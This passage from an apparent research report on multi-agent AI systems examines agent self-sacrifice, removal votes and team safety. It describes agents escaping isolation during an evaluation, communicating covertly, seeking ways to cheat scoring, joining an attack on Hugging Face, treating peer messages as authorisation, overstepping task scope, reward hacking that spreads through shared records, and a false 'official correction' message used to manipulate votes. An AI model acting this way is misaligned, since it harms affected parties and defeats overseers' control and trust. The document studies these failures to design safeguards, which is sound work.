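If removal may become necessary, the agents should agree on the rule before the shortage begins. In the fatal setting, all seven runs that first removed someone in the opening three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that first did so in round seven or later. This may be partly because healthier groups acted sooner, but the lake's arithmetic also favours early removal.

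A deferred law can work if its trigger leaves enough time. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed a law that would reduce the group if the stock fell below 60% of capacity. The law removed a member in the next round, and nobody starved.

#### Preview the removal itself

Rehm's preview ran each law only under current conditions, so it could not show whom a deferred law would remove. A designer should also run the law under the conditions that trigger it and show voters the result, because an agent that does not know it is the likely victim has not agreed to being removed. This will make some laws harder to pass, especially if voters find their own names in the result.

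A lottery could avoid this problem if the software draws the name only when the trigger is reached. No agent would then have a name to hide during the vote, and all agents would face the same risk. The software should make the draw because the supposed lottery in Rehm's game favoured the first agent on the list. None of these experiments tested a real lottery, so the designer would have to check whether agents approve it.

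#### Leave out irrelevant labels

Identity labels on a ballot can split the group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had agents vote one another out of a game until few enough remained. No agent lost anything by leaving, and each removal needed about two-thirds of the votes. When agents could see labels showing each one's supposed model family, they formed factions by label, even if the researchers had shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. In groups of 12, showing the true labels lowered the success rate by 39% relative to groups without labels. The operator can keep the labels in the logs and leave them off the ballot.

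#### Control the facts that voters see

In a small additional test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal when fish were abundant. The most effective message was written as an official correction and falsely stated that the lake could not feed everyone and that the victim had consented and would receive support after leaving. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. The software should therefore supply the resource figures and record consent directly from the agent concerned, and voters should be able to tell this information apart from other agents' messages.

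#### Separate misconduct from scarcity

Requiring evidence of misconduct and a warning before removal can protect an agent from a false accusation. But it would also block every removal in a shortage that nobody caused. A designer who wants to allow removal for both misconduct and scarcity needs separate rules, one requiring proof of a violation and the other requiring proof that the group cannot support everyone.

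## When agents gave up their own runs: the July 2026 OpenAI evaluation

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI gave up their own runs for a group that nobody had designed or authorised, whereas the agents in the lake simulation had voted on removal under a designer's rules. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

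Wijk and colleagues published an independent investigation of the agents' behavior on 26 August 2026. Two of its three authors work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents could hope to benefit from joining the attack, so joining was not in itself a sacrifice. An AI classifier found that 97 of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour wanted information about how their own tasks would be scored, while only 21 showed an interest in helping their peers or the group. The experiments in which agents put their own runs at risk are better evidence of sacrifice, because an agent could lose its whole run while the others used the result.

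### Volunteers and recruiters

Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Many of these tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents that found the group were therefore probably stuck. They also all wanted a way to get a passing score that would work on any task, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds.

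The agents could learn some of what they wanted to know only if one of them risked its own run. Some experiments could leave an agent unable to finish its task. Others produced a result only after the agent had submitted its answer and its run had ended, so that agent could never use it.

The first volunteers came forward without being recruited. On 9 July, an agent called 49903 proposed a test whose result would reach the group after the tester's run was over, and several agents near the end of their budgets soon tried it. One reasoned that it would not see the result but that running the test would be altruistic.

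After this first wave, the tests largely stopped until a coordinator revived them. This agent had a large budget and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It put long-running agents in charge of the experiments and told them to recruit agents with little budget left. Only the recruits risked losing their runs in these experiments.

Recruiters argued that the recruit had little to lose, that hundreds of others would benefit, and that it had already promised. They do not appear to have offered anything in return. Explicit trades between agents were rare, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. In one case, the agent authorising an experiment told the recruit to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for permanent death. The recruit went ahead because it believed that its score was already lost and that the team wanted the test.

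Recruitment may have eased the volunteer's dilemma, since an agent whose job is to find a volunteer does not wait for one to come forward. But the group was poor at limiting how many agents took the same risk. In one early case, a single agent tried a dangerous experiment, its run ended at once, and the others soon warned against repeating it. Later that day, several agents ran another risky experiment on themselves and fell silent before anyone warned the group to stop. Seven agents stopped running in the five minutes before that warning, compared with at most four in any other five-minute period over the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the experiments caused these seven exits. If they did, most of the losses were unnecessary, because one or two would have been enough to show the danger.

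The group learned little in return. None of the agents recruited for the scoring tests on 10 July seems to have produced a result. On 11 July, one recruit, with technical help from several others, revealed part of a single command that the scoring system used. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had found no general method they trusted to get a passing score.

### Three agents that faced the choice

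An agent called EARLY[big], whose name OpenAI partly redacted, was an unusual recruit because it still had a very large budget. It worried that ending its run would give the team information but forfeit its own chance. Other agents told it to sacrifice itself immediately. It then reasoned that its utility was perhaps "already near zero" and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. The investigators found this case late and could not determine how the experiment went.

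KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task. It first reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that it should "obey collective", but then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A had no score left to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A noted that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and total expected benefit favoured going ahead. It appears to have run the experiment, though the investigators could not confirm this.

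The third agent, 49903, had proposed the tests. While preparing to submit its own answer, it planned a more ambitious version. It was more than 90% confident that the flag it already had was correct, and the new test would help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5%. It put the risk that the test would spoil its submission at perhaps more than 20%. It removed the test minutes before submitting.

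The most obvious difference is that EARLY[big] and KAM1196A thought their own scores were worth little, while 49903 thought its score was worth protecting. The reports also mention no pressure on 49903 to continue, so its withdrawal does not show how it would have responded to a recruiter.

### The check that OpenAI never ran

EARLY[big] and KAM1196A underestimated what they would lose by giving up their runs because they were wrong about the scoring. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they expected the scoring system to check how each agent had found its flag. An agent that had already seen its flag without solving the task called itself "poisoned" and assumed it would fail whatever it did next.

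OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. Any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The mistake led agents to underestimate what they were giving up and overestimate what the group would gain. Suppose a poisoned agent believes it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment has a 1% chance of finding a method that will let 300 others pass. It expects to give up 0.02 passes so that the group can gain 3. In fact, it is giving up a near-certain pass, and the group gains nothing because the others can already pass without the method, so no relatedness weight would justify the loss.

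The recruiters probably believed what they told their recruits, since they shared their mistaken view of the scoring. So an agent can be talked into a worthless sacrifice without anyone lying to it. The claim about saving hundreds made this worse, because multiplying a tiny chance of success by hundreds of agents can make almost any single loss look small. In the example, the group would still expect to gain 3 passes even if the recruit knew it was giving up a certain pass.

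A designer can reduce this risk by telling agents accurately what their work would score if they stopped now. Another remedy is to offer a stuck agent credit that it would lose by crashing its run. OpenAI plans to use more graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely. If correctly reporting an impossible task earned half a point, an agent that crashed its run instead would lose that half point. That might deter an agent that cares mostly about its own score, but not one that believes sacrificing its run will save hundreds of others.

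Even a successful experiment would have been bad for OpenAI, because the agents were looking for a better way to cheat on a test that OpenAI uses to find out what its models can do.

### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' decisions look more reasonable than they were. Copies of Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

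The published cases also do not show how often recruitment worked. They include agents that agreed, but no count of those that recruiters failed to persuade. Three recruits out of four agents approached would suggest that agents were very willing to give up their runs, while three out of 300 would suggest that recruiters had found a few exceptions.

The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The investigators also could not experiment on the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to researchers. Any explanation of why the agents accepted losses must therefore rely on what the agents wrote, what OpenAI has disclosed about training, and experiments with other models.

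### Five explanations

The explanations below can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what should make an agent more willing to give up its run.

| Explanation | What should make an agent more willing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on group reward | A larger gain for the group | Agents that ignore the size of the gain |
| Training as subagents | A clear instruction | Agents that volunteer unasked |
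| Sycophancy under peer pressure | Repeated requests, or requests from more peers | Agents that refuse under heavy pressure |
| Patterns from human writing | Talk of duty, teamwork or honour | Large differences between models trained on similar text |
| Low private cost | A belief that the agent's own score is already lost | Agents that give up a score they still value |

#### Group reward

An agent trained on group reward may keep giving up its own score for a larger gain elsewhere, even when the operator scores it individually. This is consistent with the behavior of the first volunteers, who acted without orders and described their tests as helping others, and with KAM1196A's final appeal to the total expected benefit.

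OpenAI's account offers some support for this. The company trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It found that agents in training sometimes improvised their own channels when they lacked the tool, and that training then reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from multi-agent training. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. However, these findings are about communication, and agents can learn to talk to one another without learning to give up their scores. OpenAI also has not said whether the agents shared a reward.

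This explanation fits the behavior of 49903 less well. If its test had a 4% chance of letting just ten other agents pass, the group could expect to gain 0.4 passes, while 49903 could expect to lose about 0.2. An agent that weighted every teammate's score equally with its own would have run the test. The figures 49903 wrote down seem to concern only its own submission.

#### Deference to instructions

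An agent that learned as a subagent to follow its orchestrator's instructions might treat a stranger's message as an order. KAM1196A sounded much like such a subagent when it wrote that it should obey the collective. OpenAI describes a similar case in which an agent decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

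Deference doesn't explain the first volunteers, who had no coordinator, or agent 49903, which changed its plan without being told to. Direct assignments were also a minor reason for joining the attack, appearing in the reasoning of 25 of the 100 sampled agents. Instructions may have mattered more in the self-risking experiments, where recruits often waited for permission.

OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If its later models ignore recruiters but still give up their runs when nobody asks, deference can't have been the only cause.

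#### Peer pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. It differs from deference because persistence or numbers can produce it even when the other party has no authority. KAM1196A is the clearest example. When it tried to delay, a recruiter pressed it, and in its final reasoning it repeated the recruiter's main points, that its score was already damaged, that many others would benefit, and that it had made a promise. One agent that joined the attack gave a simpler reason, that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

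But some agents saw the same messages and refused to take part. OpenAI quotes two of them, which called the activity unethical or clearly improper. In another exchange, an agent asked the group if it could email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it. The first agent seems to have shown restraint, but it was also giving way to a peer.

Zarov and colleagues modelled their simulated cyberattack on the July incident. The agents that refused to take part did so despite repeated urging from confederates among them. Pressure alone was therefore not enough to make that model join an attack, though the model might have been easier to persuade if only its own run had been at stake.

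#### Human writing

Language models learn from stories in which people keep promises and give their lives for their comrades, and the July agents may have been imitating such stories. The agents wrote about sacrifice, fairness and honouring commitments, which fits this explanation. But they would probably have used the same words whatever their motive, because they learned to talk about motives from human writing.

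The ballot tests in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* give better evidence, since a short note about duty or self-interest largely determined whether agents voted for their own removal. The effect appeared in models from several developers, as expected if it came from shared training text. A recruiter's appeal to save hundreds may have worked much like the note about duty.

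This explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any result. Human writing is also full of people who refuse to die for a cause, so the same explanation could equally account for why 49903 withdrew. It becomes useful only if it can predict which kind of story a given prompt will bring out.

#### Low private cost

The simplest explanation is that many agents thought they had nothing to lose. This fits EARLY[big], the recruit that accepted permadeath, and the withdrawal of 49903. Agents also protected others that still seemed to have a chance. One agent that had not yet seen its flag asked about using a risky new technique, and the technique's developer advised it to wait because the agent's clean record was more valuable.

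However, the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which distorts this pattern. Most of the recruits that agreed would have had little to lose even if what they stood to lose made no difference to their decisions. EARLY[big] is a more informative case because it had a very large budget, but it agreed only after deciding that its score was already close to worthless.

Having little to lose does not by itself give an agent a reason to help. A selfish agent with no chance of passing would be indifferent between helping and doing nothing. To help, it needs some further motive, even a small one, such as concern for the group's result or a habit of obeying. The July cases therefore suggest that agents' beliefs about what they would lose strongly affected which of them accepted, and that one or more of the other four explanations accounts for their motive, though the cases do not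 show which.

### Weaker cooperation between Claude agents

If human writing were enough to produce this behavior, models from other developers should show it too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published two weeks before the reports on the incident, describes much weaker cooperation between copies of its Claude models.

In one experiment, groups of agents had 12 hours to build a computer game, with a forum for discussing the work. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made changes that often conflicted, and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both did a lot of work on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

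In another experiment, three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. They did not know about one another at first and soon began sabotaging one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between their versions of the program, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. This is the closest parallel in Anthropic's experiments to the July sacrifices, but the agents reached this outcome by bargaining as equals. The agent that proposed the contest also looked for performance measures that would favour its own version.

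The Claude agents in Anthropic's rewriting experiment had incompatible goals, while OpenAI's July agents faced a common obstacle that one discovery might remove for all of them. Anthropic did run one test with a common goal, in which 45 agents searched for security flaws and shared a forum. The group found about as many flaws per token as agents working alone in the parts of the code that both covered. But no agent in that test could help the others by giving up its own run. Anthropic's results count against the idea that all advanced models cooperate readily, but because the two companies' agents worked under very different conditions, they don't show that OpenAI's training caused the difference in behavior.

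Anthropic also found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, a weakness that may help to explain the mistake about the scoring. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and some of the decisive facts were known to only one member. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. A team of copies can easily settle on a shared error, so the designer shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

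### Experiments since September 2026

Later experiments have tested parts of these explanations, though none of them used the model behind most of the incident.

#### Whether agents calculate

The July agents often justified their decisions by comparing gains and losses, but models do not always act on such comparisons. In the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues published in October, several models could identify the better choice when asked but mostly ignored the risk when they played. So the words "sacrifice rational" in an agent's reasoning are weak evidence that a calculation changed its decision.

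GPT-5.6 Sol is more relevant because it took part in the incident. In Malenfant's test with a scripted partner, Sol would not choose a safety check if doing so meant even a small loss, so it is unlikely that Sol always accepts losses for others. The test stated Sol's payoffs exactly. The July agents had no such statement, which left a recruiter more room to tell them what they stood to lose.

#### Whether agents help because they are copies

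An agent might give up its run because it regards the other agents as itself. The July agents had some reason to think this way. Agents with the same task called one another "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed teams.

*Liquid intelligence*, an essay on possible causes of the incident, reports that GPT Sol cooperates more in a public goods game when told it is playing against itself. Long and Teplica found the same effect in older models, where it depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The essay also questions the group-reward explanation, arguing that the effects of such training should show up in newer models. Players in the game only contribute to a shared pool, which means giving up far less than a whole run.

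A design in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) comes closer to the July choice. Two instances of a model each need credits to continue, and one starts with too few. The main agent must choose whether its own instance or the other one ends, and the instance that continues gets more credits. The experimenters can call the other instance a "continuation" of the agent or a "fork" without changing the rest of the description. If that one word changes the agent's choice, then the agent's view of who counts as itself affects the choice separately from the number of credits at stake. The experimenters also present the choice themselves, so pressure from a recruiter can't explain the result.

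#### Whether group reward produces sacrifice

The most direct test of the group-reward explanation comes from the shared-reward model that Zarov and colleagues described in November. In their undersea simulation, crews often drew lots to decide which two members would leave and die. At the first stage tested, 61% of the agents chosen this way left. The share peaked at 77% and ended at 68%, which was not significantly different from the start, so training on a shared reward did not produce a lasting increase in willingness to leave.

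Giving in the public goods game also broke down more often in the final round. Nobody contributed in that round in 23% of runs at training step 100, compared with 71% from step 150 onward. Giving up a run is similar in that it is also an agent's last move. Zarov and colleagues conclude that their model's cooperation became more conditional. It cooperated reliably when something enforced cooperation or rewarded it within the game, and less when cooperation depended on trust.

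In one of the two crews that ran out of air, an agent called Dale drew the lot on the first day and said it would leave if the group thought it should. Nobody insisted. On the seventh day it was still aboard, reasoning that leaving meant certain death, while staying gave it some chance of surviving if the figures were slightly wrong. KAM1196A also hesitated after making a commitment, but a recruiter pressed it to keep its word. Pressure from recruiters may have partly substituted for the enforcement that a formal contract provides.

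The shared-reward model is smaller than frontier models and had far less reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's training could have had a different effect. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its own score and the other for the group's. Experimenters could then give both the same chance to make a sacrifice, and separately vary what the agent believes its score is worth, how much the others would gain, and whether anyone asks it to make the sacrifice.

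## Testing a design and watching it in use

An operator who wants to know whether agents will accept a loss can be misled by measuring each agent's own score. In the repair team, the agent that crashes its session scores zero, although the crash raises the team's expected total from 2.5 repairs to 3.2. An operator who replaced the lowest scorer after every job would keep removing the agent that had helped most.

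### What individual scores hide

In a 2004 contest, each computer program played the prisoner's dilemma against every other program over many rounds. In each round, both programs scored 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The program with the highest total won.

The University of Southampton entered four groups of 28 programs in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* that the programs recognised members of their own group by their opening moves. Each group had a leader. The other members gave up their chance of winning by cooperating with the leader while it defected against them. They also defected against outsiders, which held down the scores of the leader's rivals.

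Over 200 rounds, a leader could score 1,000 points against a member that scored nothing. Two programs that cooperated throughout would have scored 600 each, so the sacrifice lowered the pair's total by 200 points. It made sense only because the contest rewarded the single highest score.

Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival programs, give the scores for the league without random errors in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Southampton programs took the first three of 223 places, and the winner scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best outsider. Lewis (2004), announcing the win for the university in *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, quoted a team member as saying that their solution beat tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. *Tit for Tat*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the contest, noted that tit-for-tat apparently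 still outscored the average Southampton program. Both claims can be true, since the first is about Southampton's best program and the second is about its average.

The sacrifice does not always show up as a low score. Rogers and colleagues also simulated contests in which one move in ten went wrong at random. With one leader, four members and 18 outsiders, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round, the members 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. The members lost points to their leader but gained more by cooperating reliably with one another, while random errors kept disrupting cooperation among the outsiders. When the researchers repeatedly removed the program with the lowest running total, the leader won every contest.

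The leader's own score was misleading too. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders but scored 22% more than an ordinary tit-for-tat program in the same simulation. An operator who picked it as the best agent and used it alone would lose that advantage. The operator should therefore record the group's total as well as individual scores, and rerun the top scorers among agents that have no reason to help them.

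### Why safe agents can form an unsafe team

Testing agents one at a time can also miss dangers that appear only in a group. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group need not share the safety properties of its members. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group. Suppose every agent stops when the operator tells it to, but also picks up any work that a teammate has left unfinished. If the operator stops one agent because its task is harmful, a second agent will resume the task, even though each agent has obeyed every order it received.

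*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much a team can change an agent's behavior. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that could see the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% among agents that saw only honest work.

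What the operator told a lone agent also affected whether it cheated. When the operator added one sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A test of a team design therefore has to include the team's shared files as well as its model and prompt.

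### Measuring how often agents accept a loss

In a test of sacrifice, the loss should be real, so an agent that accepts it should have its session closed and score zero. The wording should be neutral, since a short note can change how agents vote on their own removal. In the shared-server experiment by Cassel and colleagues, the manual explained the command for allocating capacity without mentioning the other agent or the possibility of giving. It set no goal beyond doing what the situation called for.

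For the repair team, the starting condition could be a message in which a peer asks whether anyone will send the request that crashes its sender. The agent under test has a 50% chance of finishing its own repair, and sending the request would raise its teammates' expected total by 1.2 repairs. The message doesn't name any agent, and the operator has not approved the role. Every other condition differs from this one in a single respect.

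| Condition | Change from the starting condition | Runs | Acceptance in a good design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 92 | Near 0% |
| Private cost | The agent's own chance is 5% | 92 | Near 0% |
| Group benefit | Teammates would gain 2.0 repairs | 92 | Near 0% |
| Peer pressure | Three peers ask, and keep asking | 92 | Near 0% |
| Named agent | The peer asks this agent by name | 92 | Near 0% |
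| Authorisation | The operator's instructions approve the role | 92 | Near 100% |

The prompt should give true figures for the agent's chance and the group's gain. Otherwise the test measures how well agents guess, and the agents in the July 2026 incident guessed wrong.

#### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the true acceptance rate is 10% in the starting condition and 30% under peer pressure. The number of runs needed in each condition is about

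n = (z₁ × √(2p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p is their average, 20%. The value of z₁ depends on how often the operator will tolerate a false alarm, and z₂ on how often the test should detect a real difference. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96, z₂ is 0.84 and n is 62. But the grid has five comparisons with the starting condition, and each could produce a false alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% for each comparison raises z₁ to 2.58 and n to 92, or 552 runs across all six conditions.

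Much smaller tests are close to useless. With ten runs per condition, the operator would expect one acceptance at the start and three under pressure, but a gap of two or more would occur 39% of the time even if both true rates were 20%.

Vaid's experiments are a good model for the rest of the procedure. Most used 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems, so that no single odd problem could decide the result. Vaid fixed the sample sizes and wrote down predictions before each experiment, and the language models that checked for cheating were not told which condition they were reading. In a team test, each team should count as one run, because its members influence one another.

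Team tests can use a lot of tokens. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each agent served a different person. Running 74 of its scenarios once with Claude Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, the grid would use about 25 billion. It makes sense to run the grid on short tasks with small teams, then use longer tasks only to recheck the changes that affected acceptance.

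#### Reading the results

The operator can then test several levels of private cost, with and without approval, and plot the share of agents that accept. With 92 runs per point, a measured rate of 30% is accurate to within about 9 percentage points.

Without approval, the line should stay near zero, even when the agent would lose almost nothing. With approval, it should stay near 100% as long as the loss is smaller than the group benefit. If the loss is larger, the agent should point this out and ask the operator to confirm.

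The gap between the two lines matters more than the height of either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals (the people or organisations entitled to direct it), from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. An agent that accepts the role 95% of the time with approval and 90% without it is submissive. An agent that always refuses cannot be recruited without approval, but it cannot fill the role either.

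Another test condition should have a peer falsely report that the operator has approved the role. To pass, the agent being tested needs a way to check the claim, such as a file that only the operator can write to.

Even if none of 92 agents accepts an unapproved loss in testing, the true rate could be about 3%. At that rate, a system in which peers make 1,000 requests a day for an agent to accept such a loss could lose about 30 runs a day, so the operator also needs safeguards once the team is in use.

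### Naming an owner for safety

One common failure is that no agent checks the team's combined work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. They ran most arrangements about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

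The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams usually sacrificed safety to save money. They caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

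An AI read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it once they noticed. The table shows how much various arrangements improved on an ordinary team in the sepsis task, and how much of the improvement these three behaviors account for.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
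|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both specification and lead | 31.8 | 62% |

One of the eight coders was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma.

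Catching more cases costs more, so it isn't necessarily better here. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's balance between the two as the target, and the team with both safeguards caught more cases than the single agent did. The three behaviors also explained the gap less well in the news task.

In one of the four settings Paliskara and colleagues tested, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents shared a token budget too small to finish every job. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Adding a lead improved results at every size. With a lead instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone, but teams of 16 did not.

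#### What an owner costs

In a team like that of Srinivasan and colleagues, the owner takes up to an eighth of the coders' time. It also becomes a single point of failure, because the other agents may stop checking once they know the owner is responsible.

Giving one agent control is not always enough. Paliskara and colleagues had AI personal assistants place a group order that was supposed to honour one user's request, then reran the orders that failed. With Opus 5, 47% of the reruns succeeded when only a lead agent could check out, and 46% succeeded with no change. The agent placing the order often had not read the message containing the request. When checkout was blocked until that agent had read every waiting message, 73% succeeded.

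The software should apply the same block when there is a crash. If an agent agrees to a loss and then withdraws, the software should not carry out the loss before the withdrawal message has been read. This adds a short delay.

### Limiting favours and requiring approval

A high group score can also hide losses that agents force on one another. In the shared-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without those agents' agreement, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an operator who watched only the total score would have approved of them.

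Agents can also cause harm by being helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes two agents that worked on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One sometimes needed a change to a file that the other owned. It was supposed to ask a reviewer, but after two practice tasks the reviewer was unavailable for the remaining ten. The file's owner could make the change itself, although it got no reward for this and needed nothing in return.

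Across four models, the owner did at least one such favour in 59% of the task sequences. It did just over half of these favours on its own initiative. In some tasks, the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. On those tasks, 44% of favours harmed the absent team. The rate reached 75% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but never exceeded 1.4% for Claude-Sonnet-5.5.

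Choudhury and colleagues then tried several rules with GPT-6-Luna, using 20 sequences for each.

| Rule | Tasks with a favour | Tasks the requester completed | Favours on trap tasks that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 45% |
| Ask only the reviewer for changes | 61% | 61% | 44% |
| Change only what your own task needs | 0% | 0% | – |
| No shared message channel | 20% | 20% | 33% |

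The rule about asking stopped agents from asking each other, but owners could still see the requests addressed to the reviewer and acted on them without being asked. The limit on task scope worked better because it applied to the agent making the change.

For expendable roles, this suggests that a ban on recruiting would not be enough, because agents could still volunteer. Letting an agent end its run early only if its own instructions permit it would cover both cases, but none of these studies tested such a rule.

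Owners also did fewer favours when they had fewer turns to spare. They did favours on 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with eight, and none with four. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which told owners to help where possible, raised the four-turn figure to 87%.

#### What limits and approval cost

The scope limit stopped the favours, but it also kept every requester from finishing, because the reviewer was still away. Requiring human approval carries the same risk, which a backup approver can reduce.

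Requiring approval only for irreversible losses, such as a crashed session or a destroyed robot, keeps the number of requests down. Agents could still share small amounts of tokens freely. If nobody answers a request, the agent should keep its run by default. The approver should see the agent's chance of finishing, the expected gain and anyone outside the team who might be affected, and the software should supply the figures.

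Where mistakes are reversible, feedback is an alternative with fewer drawbacks. On trap tasks, showing agents exactly which earlier change had broken something cut harmful favours from 44% to 21% without reducing favours overall. A penalty for harm cut them to 24% but also made agents help less. However, feedback comes too late to prevent the first irreversible loss.

A strict scope limit could also worsen the failure that Srinivasan and colleagues found, in which agents kept to their own part of the work and ignored harm elsewhere. The safety owner should be exempt from the limit and allowed to inspect and repair everything. Combining a strict limit with this exemption still needs testing.

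### Keeping a group log

An approval system can't catch losses that agents arrange among themselves, so the operator needs a log covering the whole group. For each loss, the log should record who asked for it, who accepted it, what gain they expected, who approved it and what the group actually gained. In the 2004 contest, a table of points for each pair of players would have shown the same few programs winning heavily against the same opponents, which the final ranking did not show.

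Reading each agent's transcript separately is not enough. Anderson cites research showing that monitors of individual agents fail when a harmful job is split into parts that look harmless.

Group logs take a lot of work to read because the number of possible pairs of agents grows much faster than the team. Nine agents form 36 pairs, while 256 agents form 32,640. A person can review the approved losses and a sample of the rest, but a model will have to read most of a large log. Anderson recommends a monitor from a different model family, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. This requires running and testing a second model.

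The log should be separate from the notes that agents share. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record with their labels, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them then cheated too. Agents might also copy unapproved sacrifices that they see recorded, though nobody has tested this.

### Letting agents decline or report

Agents rarely refuse outright. In the repositories that Choudhury and colleagues built, owners explicitly declined on 1.4% of tasks and did nothing on 32%. Silence leaves the team unsure whether to wait or ask someone else. A standard "decline" command would remove that uncertainty. Using it should not affect the agent's score, or the agent will lose something whether or not it declines.

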